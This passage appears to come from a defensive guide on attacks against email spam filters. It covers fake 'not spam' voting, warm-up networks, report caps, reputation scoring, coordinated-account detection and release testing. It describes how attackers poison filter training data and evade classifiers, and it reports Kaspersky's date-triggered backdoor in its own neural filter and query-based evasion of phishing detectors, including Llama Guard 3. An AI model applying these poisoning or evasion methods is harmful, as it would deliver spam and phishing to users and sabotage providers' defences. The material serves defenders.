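After an attack by a voting group, an operator might cut the weight of "not spam" votes to a fifth. The group would then need about five times as many votes, but a single false report would put the newsletter in the junk folder. Doubling the weight protects the newsletter but halves the number of votes the group needs. No setting is good against both attackers, so the operator needs a way to tell honest votes from dishonest ones of the same kind.

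Simple counts also favour the voting group because recipients mostly report spam that reaches the inbox, and they can vote "not spam" only on messages in the junk folder. As the filter catches more of a campaign, fewer people report it as spam, so false "not spam" votes outnumber honest reports more easily. Suppose the filter junks 99% of a campaign sent to a million people. If 2% of the 10,000 people who get it in their inbox report it, there are 200 spam reports, and a group with 1,000 accounts can outvote them five to one.

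Comparing rates instead of counts removes much of this advantage. In the example, 2% of the people with the message in their inbox reported it, and only 0.1% of those with it in their junk folder rescued it. But honest users rarely open the junk folder, so even ham is rarely rescued. The operator should compare the 0.1% with the usual rescue rate for misfiled ham.

### The Hotmail and Gmail cases

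In June 2010, Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen and several other people and companies over spam sent to users of Hotmail, its webmail service. Microsoft alleged that the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark their spam as legitimate (Scarrow, 2010, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*). In its complaint, Microsoft alleged that they moved up to 200,000 messages a day from junk folders to inboxes (MediaPost, *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters*). Microsoft had sued Mizhen before, and he settled that case for $2 million (Virus Bulletin, 2010).

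The votes allegedly misled Microsoft's staff as well as its filter. An associate of Mizhen contacted the company and argued that the messages couldn't be spam, citing statistics on how many people had moved them to their inboxes. Microsoft believed this and unblocked the mail.

The defendants also allegedly joined two Microsoft programmes for honest senders. According to Microsoft's (2010) blog post about the case, one of these gives bulk senders reports on how users view their mail. The reports help an honest shop learn that customers are tired of its mail, but an attacker can use them to check whether false votes are working. The same post describes how a spammer could get a message accepted by mailing it to thousands of accounts they control, then send it to everyone else.

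Gmail has had similar trouble. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, described at least four large attempts to skew its filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, in which some of the most advanced spammer groups marked huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Bursztein gave no figures for how many false reports they submitted or how much extra spam got through, so the case is better evidence of how often such attacks happen than of how well they work.

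Google has also seen feedback weaponisation, though Bursztein's examples come from outside email. In 2017 a group of users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app, hoping to lower its ranking in the app stores. A post on a black market discussed how to use Google to eliminate a competitor. Bursztein lists rivalry, revenge and covering one's tracks as motives.

In email, the competitor may need very few reports. Google advises senders to keep their spam rate below 0.1% and to avoid reaching 0.3%, according to Leave Me Alone, a company that sells inbox-cleaning software. Suppose a newsletter has 10,000 Gmail subscribers, five of whom honestly report an issue as spam. If the rate is simply reports divided by messages, the competitor can raise it from 0.05% to 0.31% by subscribing with 26 accounts and reporting the issue from each. Gmail won't necessarily block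 a newsletter that passes the limit. Fastmail's *What if "This is spam" really isn't?* says that most providers look for multiple reports, but this only protects a sender against isolated mistakes, since the competitor can submit as many reports as it has accounts.

### Votes for sale

Much of the more recent evidence comes from companies that openly sell favourable votes. To make a new sender look popular, a "warm-up" service has a network of mailboxes exchange messages, reply to them and take them out of the spam folder. Katim's *Email Warmup Guide* advertises a network of more than 50,000 mailboxes. Senders often use these services to prepare for cold email, which is unsolicited mail to potential business customers.

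GMass ran one of the largest networks, which worked with more than 80,000 accounts at a time. It closed the network on 31 January 2023, after Google threatened to withdraw the company's access to Gmail's programming interface. Saleshandy received a similar notice and stopped warming up Google accounts, but not accounts with other providers. A rival service, lemwarm, had already switched in August 2022 to IMAP, a standard protocol that ordinary mail programs use, and continued to operate.

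Warm-up companies do not regard themselves as attackers. emailexpert's *The Deliverability Schism* quotes one defence of the practice, which describes it as "infrastructure simulation" rather than manipulation. It also quotes M3AAWG, an industry group against email abuse, which in November 2025 called attempts to simulate engagement "not acceptable in any manner". The group's members include Microsoft, Apple, Google and Yahoo, according to Spam Resource (2025). The motive makes little difference to the filter, because a "not spam" vote on a message that nobody wanted is a false label whoever paid for it.

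These networks let many small senders combine their influence. A customer with one mailbox could hardly change how a filter classifies mail, but thousands of other members, who need not know one another, treat the customer's messages favourably. The mailboxes also belong to real businesses with real correspondence, so each one looks legitimate when the operator examines it alone.

The exchanges leave a pattern. In September 2026 the email company Validity launched Heatwave, a blocklist of more than a million domains used to fake engagement between controlled accounts. Unspam's *Email Deliverability News 2026* (2026) names Comcast and Proofpoint among the organisations using or evaluating it. Spam Resource (2026) expects the list to make cold email easier to filter, though mailbox providers were already catching some of it. If so, paying for false votes may make a sender easier to identify.

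### What a cap on reports achieves

Bursztein's first recommendation against vote gaming is to keep a small group of users or network addresses from supplying much of the training data. The simplest way is to cap the number of reports counted from each account.

Suppose 10,000 honest users each vote once on a campaign, and 95% of them vote "spam". An attacker controls 200 accounts, each of which votes "not spam" on 500 copies.

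| Controlled accounts | Cap per account | False votes that count | Spam reports as a share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | None | 100,000 | 8.6% |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 86% |
| 20,000 | 5 | 100,000 | 8.6% |

With n honest users, a share p of whom report spam, and m controlled accounts whose votes count up to c times each, the share in the last column is

p · n / (n + m · c).

The attacker gets a majority for "not spam" once this falls below one half, which happens when

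m · c > (2p − 1) · n.

Here the right-hand side is 9,000. Without a cap, the attacker needs 19 accounts with 500 votes each. A cap of five votes per account raises that number to 1,801, and a cap of one raises it to 9,001. The only effect of lowering the limit from 500 votes to five is to multiply the number of accounts needed by about 100.

The protection this gives depends on the price of an account. Claburn (2010), in *Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again*, reported Microsoft's allegation that one defendant supplied verified Hotmail accounts for as little as $15 per thousand. At that price, the cap costs an attacker who needs 20,000 accounts instead of 200 an extra $297. If accounts cost a dollar each, it would cost the attacker an extra $19,800. A cap therefore works best for a provider that also makes accounts expensive to open and closes fake ones quickly. Bursztein points out that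 limits of this kind have themselves driven the trade in accounts and network addresses.

Even a very low cap might not have affected the scheme that Microsoft described in 2010. If the defendants had spread 200,000 votes a day over two million accounts, each account would have voted once every ten days. A cap would not affect the competitor in the newsletter example either, because 26 accounts with one report each are enough.

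The operator must also choose what the cap applies to. A cap per campaign lets honest users report as many different campaigns as they like, but an attacker who rewords an advertisement so that it looks like many campaigns gets a new allowance for each. A weekly cap on all of an account's reports prevents this but discards some reports from honest people who receive a lot of spam.

### Weights that fall with each report

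Instead of a sudden cut-off, the operator can give each further report from an account less weight, which is another of Bursztein's suggestions. If the k-th report counts as r^(k−1), where r is below 1, the total weight of an account can never exceed

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r).

With r = 0.8 the limit is 5. The 200 accounts would then have a combined weight of about 1,000, and spam reports would make up 86% of the total, just as with a cap of five.

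A gentler rule counts an account's k-th report as 1/k of a normal one, so 500 reports from one account add up to about 6.8, and the spam share is 84%. The loss is small, and honest users who report often keep some influence. Their 50th report counts as 0.02 of a normal one, compared with about 0.00002 when r = 0.8 and nothing under the cap.

Both rules give the most weight to an account's first vote, so an attacker gains by spreading votes over many accounts. If 20,000 accounts vote once each, the spam share falls to 32% under either rule. To do better, the operator needs a way to tell the first vote of an attacker's account from that of an honest user.

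### Giving accounts a reputation

*User trustworthiness*, a 2016 patent by Pujara, Ramarao and colleagues, describes a system that gives every account a trust score for a particular action, such as reporting spam, and sorts the accounts into tiers. The system uses the tiers or scores when it turns votes into a decision about a message, and updates each score using votes from that account and from others. Scoring each action separately helps because an account may be reliable about obvious spam but dishonest about one newsletter.

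Probability theory suggests how much a score should count. If a user's votes are right with probability q, each vote multiplies the odds in its favour by q / (1 − q). Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the odds, so the vote should have weight

ln(q / (1 − q)).

A user who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.9, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, and one who is right half the time gets zero. One vote from the first user outweighs seven from users like the second. A new account should start near zero, so that newly bought accounts have almost no influence until they have a record.

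An attacker can build that record by voting honestly for a while. Suppose the operator estimates an account's reliability from its past votes, adding one imaginary right vote and one imaginary wrong vote so that a short record doesn't produce extreme values. The weight is then

ln((right votes + 1) / (wrong votes + 1)).

After 20 correct reports of obvious spam, an account has a weight of 3.0. It can then cast 20 false votes before its weight falls to zero, even if the operator discovers every one. Counting each discovered false vote as ten mistakes reduces the number of false votes to two. But the same rule would lower the weight of an honest user with 19 right votes and one wrong vote from 2.3 to 0.6, so the operator would lose much of the useful information in honest users' reports.

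The operator also needs to know which past votes were right. Assuming the majority was right is dangerous. In the example without a cap, 91% of the votes were "not spam", so the system would raise the scores of the 200 controlled accounts and lower those of 9,500 honest users. The attacker would then need fewer votes next time. It is safer to grade accounts on messages that the provider's own analysts have checked.

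Reputation fails against an attacker who takes over accounts that already have a good one. It is also weak against warm-up networks, whose members may earn a good reputation by reporting ordinary spam honestly. The formula also treats votes as independent evidence. If one attacker controls 1,000 accounts, it counts that attacker's opinion 1,000 times, and the operator can correct this only by discovering that the accounts act together.

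### Finding accounts that vote together

*Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) is the main study of this problem and introduced the term "vote gaming attack". It analysed four months of votes at a large webmail provider. Spammers were using bots (automated programs) to control large numbers of hijacked accounts, and the false votes from these accounts let the spammers' network addresses keep sending for longer.

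Ramachandran and colleagues found that existing detectors, including clustering methods for finding hijacked accounts that send spam, could not identify these accounts. An account that only receives mail and votes on it gives these methods little evidence, and its age and most of its activity look normal because its real owner may still use it. But the same attacker directs all of these accounts. Ramachandran (2011) argues in the dissertation *Mitigating spam using network-level features*, which also covers vote gaming, that a bot can't act independently of the others in its network, which gives the defender a chance to observe their coordination.

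Their solution was a new clustering method that looks for coordinated voting and is designed to handle very large numbers of accounts. To see why shared votes can be so revealing, suppose a provider has a million honest accounts, and each marks mail from five senders as not spam in a month, with the senders chosen at random from 100,000 equally popular ones.

| Senders that two accounts both rescued | Chance for a given honest pair | Expected number of honest pairs |
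|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.025% | 125 million |
| At least 2 | 2 in 100 million | 10,000 |
| At least 3 | 6 in 10 trillion | 0.3 |

Sharing one sender is not evidence of coordination, because 125 million pairs of honest accounts do so by chance, but sharing three would be very unusual. If the operator links any two accounts that share at least three senders, honest accounts should remain almost entirely unlinked, while accounts that all vote for the same list of senders form a dense cluster.

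An attacker can avoid such links by having each account vote on fewer campaigns. Suppose the voting group has 100 campaigns from different senders and needs 9,001 votes on each. If every account votes on every campaign, 9,001 accounts are enough. If each account votes on at most two, the group needs about 450,000. At $15 per thousand accounts, the cost rises from $135 to about $6,750. Grouping accounts therefore raises the attacker's costs much as a cap does, but it works even against attackers who already stay below the cap.

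### What a false positive rate of 0.17% means

Ramachandran and colleagues' method detected 1.1 million suspect accounts with a false positive rate of 0.17%. They describe it as nearly ten times as effective as existing clustering methods. The number of legitimate accounts it wrongly flagged depends on what the 0.17% is a percentage of.

A false positive rate normally means the share of innocent accounts that a method flags. Across 100 million innocent accounts, a rate of 0.17% would mean 170,000 wrongly flagged, or about 15% of the 1.1 million suspects. But some people use the term for the share of flagged accounts that are innocent, in which case only about 1,900 of the suspects would be innocent. The reported rate could have either meaning, and the two counts differ by a factor of about 90, so an operator comparing detectors should ask for the number of innocent accounts flagged as well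 as the rate.

Under the usual meaning, the method also becomes less useful as attacks become rarer. Suppose another provider has 100 million honest accounts and only 50,000 controlled ones. Even if the method found all 50,000, it would also flag 170,000 honest accounts, so 77% of the flagged accounts would be honest.

How the provider treats the suspects matters at least as much. If it ignores their votes, 170,000 innocent people lose a small influence they probably never knew they had, but if it closes their accounts, those people lose their mail. A method accurate enough to justify ignoring votes may therefore be far too inaccurate to justify closing accounts.

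### Honest people who agree

The example with random senders makes grouping look safer than it is, because real senders are not equally popular. If the filter wrongly junks mail from three big shops in the same week, thousands of honest customers will rescue mail from all three and appear to be acting together. As with messages, rare features are better evidence, so two accounts with an obscure sender in common are more suspicious than two with a national bank in common.

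Rarity doesn't solve the whole problem either. Members of an astronomy club may all mark its newsletter, an equipment shop's catalogue and a small observatory's programme as not spam. All three senders are obscure, but the members have them in common because of their hobby. They may even have agreed to vote, like the charity members who organise to keep their newsletter out of the junk folder, but each of them wants the messages.

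LinkedIn separates the two questions. *Finding Clusters of Fake Accounts at Scale*, a 2016 talk at the engineering conference @Scale, describes how the company's system first groups accounts with common characteristics, then scores each group as benign or malicious. The second step is necessary because the first finds only similarity. For the astronomy club, a mail provider might check whether the accounts were opened years apart, log in from different places and correspond with people outside the group. A shared network address alone is weak evidence, since everyone in an office or university may have the same one.

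Language models probably make the scoring step harder. A program can now give every account its own plausible correspondence, so a mailbox's contents are weaker evidence that a real person owns it. Spamhaus, an organisation that publishes blocklists, describes cold emailers who use language models to reword one message, send it from large sets of throwaway domains and fake engagement with it. If each controlled account marks a differently worded message from a different domain as not spam, the accounts appear to have no votes in common. The operator would have to group the messages into campaigns before comparing the votes.

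Timing is also easy to vary. In Antonakaki and Ioannidis's Telegram experiment, spreading posts over six hours was enough to make timing useless as a clue. That experiment did not include votes, however, and a language model can't disguise which campaign a vote supports. A controlled account can behave like any other user the rest of the time, but it must eventually vote for the campaign it exists to promote, and each such vote gives the operator another chance to connect it with the other controlled accounts.

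### Separating reports from penalties

All of these methods will miss some attackers, so the provider should also limit what a successful group can do. Bursztein advises against letting feedback trigger penalties directly. The provider should first assess whether the feedback is authentic, then combine it with other signals before deciding anything.

The operator can apply a user's vote to that user's own mailbox immediately, but demand much stronger evidence before the vote affects other people. If a user reports a newsletter as spam, the filter can send later issues to that user's junk folder, because no one else suffers if the report was dishonest. Google Cloud tells senders that a "Not Spam" click helps mail from the same address reach Gmail inboxes. If such a click affected only the user who made it, the voting group would get spam delivered only to its own mailboxes.

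For the newsletter, that evidence might come from comparing new subscribers with old ones. Suppose 100 honest people joined the list in the past month, along with the competitor's 26 accounts. All 26 false reports came from these 126 newcomers, a rate of 21%, while the 9,900 older subscribers made the five honest reports, a rate of 0.05%. A real decline in the newsletter's quality should annoy older subscribers too. A patient competitor could subscribe a year in advance, but would have to maintain the accounts all year.

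Random delivery gives similar protection against vote gaming. According to GMass, Gmail tests new campaigns by sending some messages to the inbox and some to spam, then watching how each set of recipients reacts. Suppose an advertisement goes to a million accounts, 20,000 of them controlled by the attacker, and the operator delivers it to the inboxes of 1,000 recipients chosen at random. Because the attacker can't choose which accounts are sampled, only about 20 of those recipients will be controlled. If 5% of the honest recipients report the message and the controlled accounts don't, the overall rate will be 4.9%, so the attacker barely changes the result.

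This test has two weaknesses. An attacker who at first mails only accounts they control will get a perfect result, so the operator should draw the sample from established accounts and ignore early results from a list that contains few of them. The test also requires delivering suspected spam to real people, which may be acceptable for an unwanted advertisement but not for a phishing message.

Automated reviewers, such as the language model that Google introduced in 2024, can examine far more reported messages than human staff could. Staff who make decisions can still be misled by false vote counts. An employee deciding whether to unblock a sender should see how many of the favourable votes came from established accounts with no apparent connection to one another, because Microsoft allegedly unblocked Mizhen's mail on the basis of a raw total.

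Averaging spam reports over time helps less against persistent attacks than against sudden ones. Google has a programme for US political committees that requires, among other things, a spam rate below 0.3% averaged over 14 days, according to Unspam. Mail from an enrolled committee still goes to spam if the recipient reports it. A committee's opponents have an obvious motive to submit false reports. If a committee sends 100,000 messages a day and normally has a spam rate of 0.1%, an opponent would need about 2,800 extra reports to push it over the limit in a single day. Over two weeks, about 200 accounts could do the same by each reporting once a day. If only five reports from each account counted, the opponent would need about 560 accounts.

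Detecting false votes doesn't reveal who paid for them. Bursztein warns against assuming that whoever benefits from fake engagement is responsible for it, because attackers have often promoted legitimate content to hide their tracks or to get innocent people penalised. The competitor could use a few easily detected accounts to vote "not spam" on the shop's newsletter, hoping the provider will penalise the shop for vote gaming. The provider can safely discard such votes, but should penalise the shop only if other evidence connects it to the accounts. Evidence that the shop's authenticated mailboxes exchanged messages with a warm-up network would be more convincing, because an outsider would have to hijack those mailboxes to fake it.

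## Testing a new filter before release and watching it afterwards

Cleaning the training data, discounting votes and adding disguised examples each produce a new version of the filter, and the operator has to decide whether to release it. The new version may do better on most mail and still let one attacker's spam through, sometimes because of the change that stopped another attacker.

### A test plan for several attackers

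Suppose the operator wants to test seven attacks. The bulk seller rewords advertisements or hides characters in them. The phisher writes from hijacked accounts or imitates real invoices. The voting group casts false "not spam" votes or plants a trigger phrase, and the competitor submits false spam reports. The tests can go in this order:

1. Measure false positives and false negatives with no attack.
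2. Measure them again under each attack alone (7 tests).
3. Do the same for every pair of attacks (21 tests).
4. Do the same for all seven at once (1 test).

Steps 2 to 4 require 29 tests, while testing every combination of the seven attacks would require 2⁷ − 1 = 127. An attack that fails alone should stay in the plan because it may work when combined with others, as Alex and colleagues found with one backdoor.

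The pairs show whether two attacks strengthen each other. If L is the share of phishing that the filter misses, the interaction between attacks a and b is

L(a, b) − L(a) − L(b) + L(no attack).

If the filter misses 2% of phishing with no attack, 5% when the phisher imitates invoices, 4% when the voting group has planted a phrase, and 15% when both happen, the interaction is 15 − 5 − 4 + 2 = 8 percentage points.

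The plan leaves out 98 combinations of three to six attacks, and one of these may be worse than any it includes. Suppose three of the attacks come from separate groups that vote to get the same phrase accepted, and the filter follows the majority of labels on messages containing it. The phrase occurs in 2,000 training messages labelled as spam, and each group adds 800 labelled as ham. One or two groups add too few ham labels to outnumber the spam labels, but all three together add 2,400 and get the phrase accepted. In the full test, the competitor also adds 500 messages with the phrase labelled as spam, so spam labels outnumber ham labels by 2,500 to 2,400. The filter therefore passes all 29 tests, but it would fail if the competitor stopped while the three groups continued.

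Whether the operator can run more tests depends mainly on how many of the attacks are poisoning, because only poisoning requires retraining. Three of the seven attacks in the original list are poisoning (the votes, the phrase and the false reports), and they can combine into eight different training sets, including the clean one. The 29-test plan already needs a filter trained on each of these sets, so running the other 98 combinations requires no more training. If all seven attacks were poisoning, the full set of tests would need 127 poisoned filters, compared with 29 for the smaller plan.

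Both plans test each attack at a single strength. Testing three strengths of each would raise the number of combinations to 4⁷ − 1 = 16,383. Small samples can also miss failures. If a filter stops all 100 test phishing messages, it could still let through as many as 3% of such messages, at 95% confidence.

### Letting the attackers adapt

If the operator tests a new filter by replaying last month's attack mail, the filter faces disguises that attackers designed for the old one. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* shows how this can make the new filter look stronger than it is. The researchers chose which words to alter by consulting one of six filters. Under the most damaging attack, the share of spam that filter caught fell from 98.8% to 7.4%. Three of the others still caught between 51% and 77%, but the researchers hadn't chosen the words to fool them.

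Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, avoided this problem by searching for fresh attacks against each version when they compared old and new image classifiers. They counted an image as a new failure if they found an attack that fooled the new version but none that fooled the old one. Such failures occurred even when the new version was more robust overall.

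Recent phishing tests also show how poorly results carry over from one system to another. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) tested eighteen attack variants on 100 phishing emails. Two kinds of forged text got 19% and 24% of the emails past a detector called Jev when used separately, and 29% when used together. If their successes had been independent, together they would have got about 38% through, so they probably fooled Jev on many of the same emails. Another trick had no effect on Jev but made a different classifier, Llama Guard 3, miss 62% of the phishing it had caught before. The paper tested several tricks by one attacker, so it doesn't show what happens when attackers have different aims.

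### Reporting by attacker and by sender

The next table gives invented results for an old and a new filter.

| Test mail | Messages | Old filter's errors | New filter's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk seller's spam | 95,000 | 1,900 (2%) | 950 (1%) |
| Voting group's spam | 4,900 | 98 (2%) | 98 (2%) |
| Phishing | 100 | 5 (5%) | 60 (60%) |
| **All spam** | 100,000 | 2,003 (2.0%) | 1,108 (1.1%) |
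| Ordinary correspondence | 90,000 | 90 (0.1%) | 45 (0.05%) |
| Other newsletters | 9,900 | 10 (0.1%) | 10 (0.1%) |
| The rival shop's newsletter | 100 | 0 | 40 (40%) |
| **All ham** | 100,000 | 100 (0.100%) | 95 (0.095%) |

Both totals improve, yet most of the phishing now gets through and the shop loses 40% of its mail. This could happen if training on advertisements disguised as newsletters made the new filter block more real newsletters and rely more on the sender's record, which looks good for a hijacked account. An operator who tests against several attackers should focus most on the worst rows, just as one who trains for the worst case focuses on the worst attack.

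A filter with a low average error rate can still block much of one sender's clean mail. Redmondmag (2025) reported Microsoft's figures for its own filter, which missed 0.003% of malicious mail and wrongly blocked 0.001% of clean mail. In a billion clean messages, 0.001% is 10,000. If all 10,000 came from one company that had sent 20,000, that company would lose half its clean mail, and the average would still be 0.001%.

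Some errors fall on particular senders. From 22 to 24 April 2025, a Microsoft model marked legitimate mail with Adobe links as spam, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*. The next day, a similar problem began with mail from Gmail accounts. The operator should therefore set a separate limit on false positives for each important group of senders. With 200 groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, about ten will look worse by chance, so the operator should use fresh mail to retest any group that exceeds its limit.

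### When an update against one attacker helps another

In the invented table, the seller's delivered advertisements fall from 1,900 to 950. The totals would be the same whether the new filter caught half of the old misses and made no new ones, or caught all 1,900 and missed 950 advertisements that the old filter stopped. In the second case, the seller has a disguise that has only just started to work.

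Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, measured this with the negative flip rate:

(messages the old filter got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all test messages).

Their tests used apps instead of messages. The positive flip rate measures changes in the other direction, and accuracy rises by the positive rate minus the negative one. In the second case above, the seller's negative flip rate is 950 / 95,000 = 1%. Ghiani and colleagues found that after updates, detectors missed up to 3–6% of the malware they had previously caught, sometimes while average performance improved. They roughly halved this share by penalizing the new model during training when its scores differed from the old model's, most heavily on examples the old model had classified correctly. A mail provider would need trustworthy labels to use this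 method, because otherwise the penalty could preserve what an attacker had taught the old filter.

Counting flips separately for each attacker and each group of senders shows who gains from an update. Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026) describes a new rule about links, meant to catch more sophisticated spam and phishing, that quarantined legitimate mail from 5 to 12 February 2026. Microsoft was defending against spammers and phishers, but the rule had the effect the competitor wants. A count of flips for such a rule would show negative flips among honest senders whose mail contains certain links, alongside positive flips for phishing.

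### Google's checks before release

Bursztein, describing practice at Google in 2018, recommends requiring a new classifier to perform accurately on a "golden dataset" of selected, labeled attacks and normal content before release. Bursztein also recommends measuring how much the new classifier differs from the previous one, for example by running both on the same traffic while only the old one's decisions affect users. The operator can compare how much mail each would deliver or examine individual messages on which they disagree.

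| Check | Bulk seller | Phisher | Voting group | Competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted test set | Exposed if the set contains the disguise | Exposed if it contains similar phishing | Exposed if it contains the group's spam | Exposed if it contains the newsletter |
| Totals from the silent trial | Exposed if much more spam would arrive | Hidden, with so few messages | Exposed if its campaigns are large | Hidden, because one newsletter is too small |
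| Individual disagreements | Exposed if the old filter caught the disguise | Exposed if the old filter caught the message and an analyst reads it | Exposed when its spam moves to the inbox | Exposed when the newsletter moves to junk |

An analyst can't read every message on which the two filters disagree. If there are 10,000 and the analyst reads 500 at random, they have only a 40% chance of seeing any of the phisher's ten. Grouping the messages by campaign and reading one from each group would find the phisher's mail more reliably, provided it forms its own group. Comparing the filters can't reveal mail disguised well enough to get past both.

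A slow attack can pass all these checks. Suppose the operator rejects a release if it junks at least three percentage points more of any sender's mail than the previous version. The competitor submits just enough false reports to raise the newsletter's rate by two points a week. The newsletter isn't in the trusted set, and its volume is too small to affect the totals. After 25 weekly releases, half of its copies go to junk, although every release passed. Also comparing each release with a version from six months earlier would reveal the change, but this check takes more work because the two versions would also disagree for many reasons unrelated to attacks.

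### Kaspersky's attack on its own filter

Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes how the security company Kaspersky tried the competitor's strategy on its own product. Kaspersky targeted DeepQuarantine, a neural network that examines technical headers and holds suspicious mail until the rest of the filter has updated and can scan it again. DeepQuarantine learns from labels that the rest of the filter produces automatically. The simulated attacker sent obvious spam with headers like those of a rival company, and DeepQuarantine learned to hold the rival's real mail.

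The first version of the attack needed more than about 5% of the training data. With 100 million training messages, that would be over five million, which monitoring would probably detect. In a second version, the attacker added a marker containing the filter's release date, so that the attack worked only on that day. This backdoor needed 0.1% of the training data, or 100,000 messages.

In both cases precision (the share of flagged messages that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that the model catches) barely changed. One likely reason is that Kaspersky put the same proportion of poisoned messages in the test data as in the training data, to imitate what would happen in practice. The test therefore counted a model's verdicts on those messages as correct if it had learned the false association. A test set drawn from the same automatic labels as the training data can't replace a trusted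 one, and even a trusted set would have exposed the attack only if it contained the rival's legitimate mail.

Kaspersky next looked for changes in the distribution of scores. Standard statistical tests on large samples found significant differences even between two models trained on clean data. On smaller samples they often found nothing, because the sample might contain no mail from the targeted company. Kaspersky settled on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far scores have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two lists of n scores, each sorted from lowest to highest, it is

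W = (1/n) Σ |s′ᵢ − sᵢ|.

Suppose 1,000 ham messages all score 0.1 under the old filter, and the new one raises the ten sent by a targeted company to 0.9. The distance is 10 × 0.8 / 1,000 = 0.008. Kaspersky judged whether a distance was unusual by measuring the distances between models trained on clean data from different periods. If those are normally below 0.002, 0.008 is a clear warning. But if the company had sent only one of the 1,000 messages, the distance would be 0.0008 and the attack would go unnoticed. The distance for that company's mail alone would be 0.8 in both cases, which is another reason to report results by sender.

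The new test detected the first two versions of the attack but not a third, in which the marker's date was a year away. Nothing unusual happens before that date, so no release check on current mail can reveal the attack. Kaspersky recommends auditing the training data for backdoors. The operator could also change the dates on trusted messages and test them again, but this helps only if the trigger is a date. A more general precaution is to keep an older filter running in the background after the release. When the trigger becomes active, the two filters will start to classify the company's mail differently, unless the older one has the same backdoor.

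### Limiting what attackers learn from tests

After release, attackers start testing the filter themselves. Bursztein advises giving them as little information as possible, as late as possible, and never a confidence score or a detailed error code. With an exact score, an attacker can see whether each small edit helped. If the attacker sees only which folder a message reached, most edits seem to make no difference.

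The second part of the advice is to limit how often anyone can test the filter. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails (2025)*, an automated attack reduced one phishing classifier's accuracy from 88.96% to 2.41%, using an average of 78 queries per message. Across the five classifiers, the attack needed between 73 and 141 queries. When the researchers cleaned up the text first, the same phishing classifier correctly classified 406 of the 431 messages that had fooled it, or 94%.

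A limit of ten tests per account would force an attacker who needs 78 to use eight accounts, which would cost 12 cents at the 2010 price of $15 per thousand. A limit on each campaign works better, if the operator can recognise rewritten versions of its messages. Delaying answers also helps, because 78 consecutive tests take little more than an hour if each answer takes a minute, but over three days if each takes an hour. Delaying all mail would annoy honest users, so a temporary hold on suspicious messages, like Kaspersky's, is more practical.

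None of this does much against the competitor, who needs only to see where the newsletter lands.

### Combining different detectors

According to Bursztein, Gmail's defences combined a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep learning classifier and other undisclosed techniques. An attacker has to get past all of them. If two detectors each miss 10% of an attack, together they miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same messages. The operator should therefore measure how often both detectors miss the same message when attackers are trying to fool both.

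In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested attacks on a malware classifier paired with a separate model that looks for samples unlike the training data. In most experiments, a human analyst inspected the 500 most unusual samples. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier called the malware harmless and the sample was not among those selected for the analyst. Some attacks that worked against the classifier worked less well against the second model, which is encouraging because the two had different designs.

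One attacker's messages can fill a fixed list of 500 and leave no room for another's, a weakness that these tests did not cover. For example, if the bulk seller sends 10,000 strange-looking messages, the phisher's ten could be left out. Taking a few messages from each campaign would prevent this.

Vendors disagree about how much a second detector adds. Microsoft (2026) reported a year of live results in which products working on top of its own filter improved the catch by an average of 0.29% for malicious mail, 0.68% for spam and 15% for promotional mail. Proofpoint, a rival, found in data from 696 customers that its filter caught a median of 27.1% more threats when placed in front of Microsoft's. The two companies tested different arrangements and chose their own definitions, and each has an interest in the answer. Live mail includes many attackers at once, but neither set of figures measures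 how one attacker's activity affects another's success, so an operator would have to test that on its own mail.

### Alarms after release

Some attacks end before a daily report appears. In the second quarter of 2026, Microsoft saw an automated fraud campaign reach more than 67,000 users in 42,000 organisations in under three hours. The campaign averaged fewer than two users per organisation, so Microsoft, as the provider, could see the pattern far more easily than any one customer could. If the messages had gone out evenly over three hours, about 3,700 people would have received one by the time an alarm went off at ten minutes.

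Bursztein recommends anomaly detection as a first line of defence because new attacks tend to produce patterns the system has not seen before. For the four attackers, it might help to set alarms for a sudden rise in similar messages, a change in what established accounts send, a surge of "not spam" votes on one campaign and a surge of spam reports from new subscribers. The phisher is again the hardest to notice, because ten messages hardly change any total.

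Alarms must also cover failures of the filter itself. Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026) describes an overload of Gmail's spam checks on 24 January. Automated monitoring alerted engineers after ten minutes, but recovery took 4 hours and 53 minutes. Meanwhile, Gmail delivered some messages with a warning that it had not scanned them. A technical fault caused the overload, not an attack, but a fraud campaign like the one Microsoft saw could have started and finished during the failure.

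### Going back to an earlier version

An operator who can't quickly repair a filter needs a way to undo the release. Bursztein advises preparing controls to delay or stop processing and deciding in advance whom to call. According to Digitpatrox, the Gmail false positives began on 25 April 2025, and Microsoft reported on 1 May that restoring the previous working model had solved the problem. Written limits for each sender group, with permission to act as soon as one is exceeded, might shorten such a delay.

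When several attackers are active, rolling back an update to stop one may also undo its protection against another. In the invented table, rollback would stop most of the phishing and restore the shop's newsletter, but the seller's deliveries would double from 950 to 1,900. If the update consists of separate parts, the operator may be able to withdraw only the harmful one. Rollback also doesn't remove poison from the training data, so the next version will learn from it again unless the operator finds and removes it. After a slow attack, the previous version may be almost as badly affected as the current one.

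The operator must then deal with mail that the faulty filter misplaced. Phishing may already be in inboxes, and the quarantine may hold both invoices and phishing, so the restored filter should rescan the inboxes and the quarantine. Where possible, the operator should move legitimate messages to the inbox automatically instead of asking users to click a link. On the second day of a Microsoft 365 outage in November 2026, phishers sent fake notices about held messages, with links to restore them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Warns of Coordinated Phishing Campaign*.
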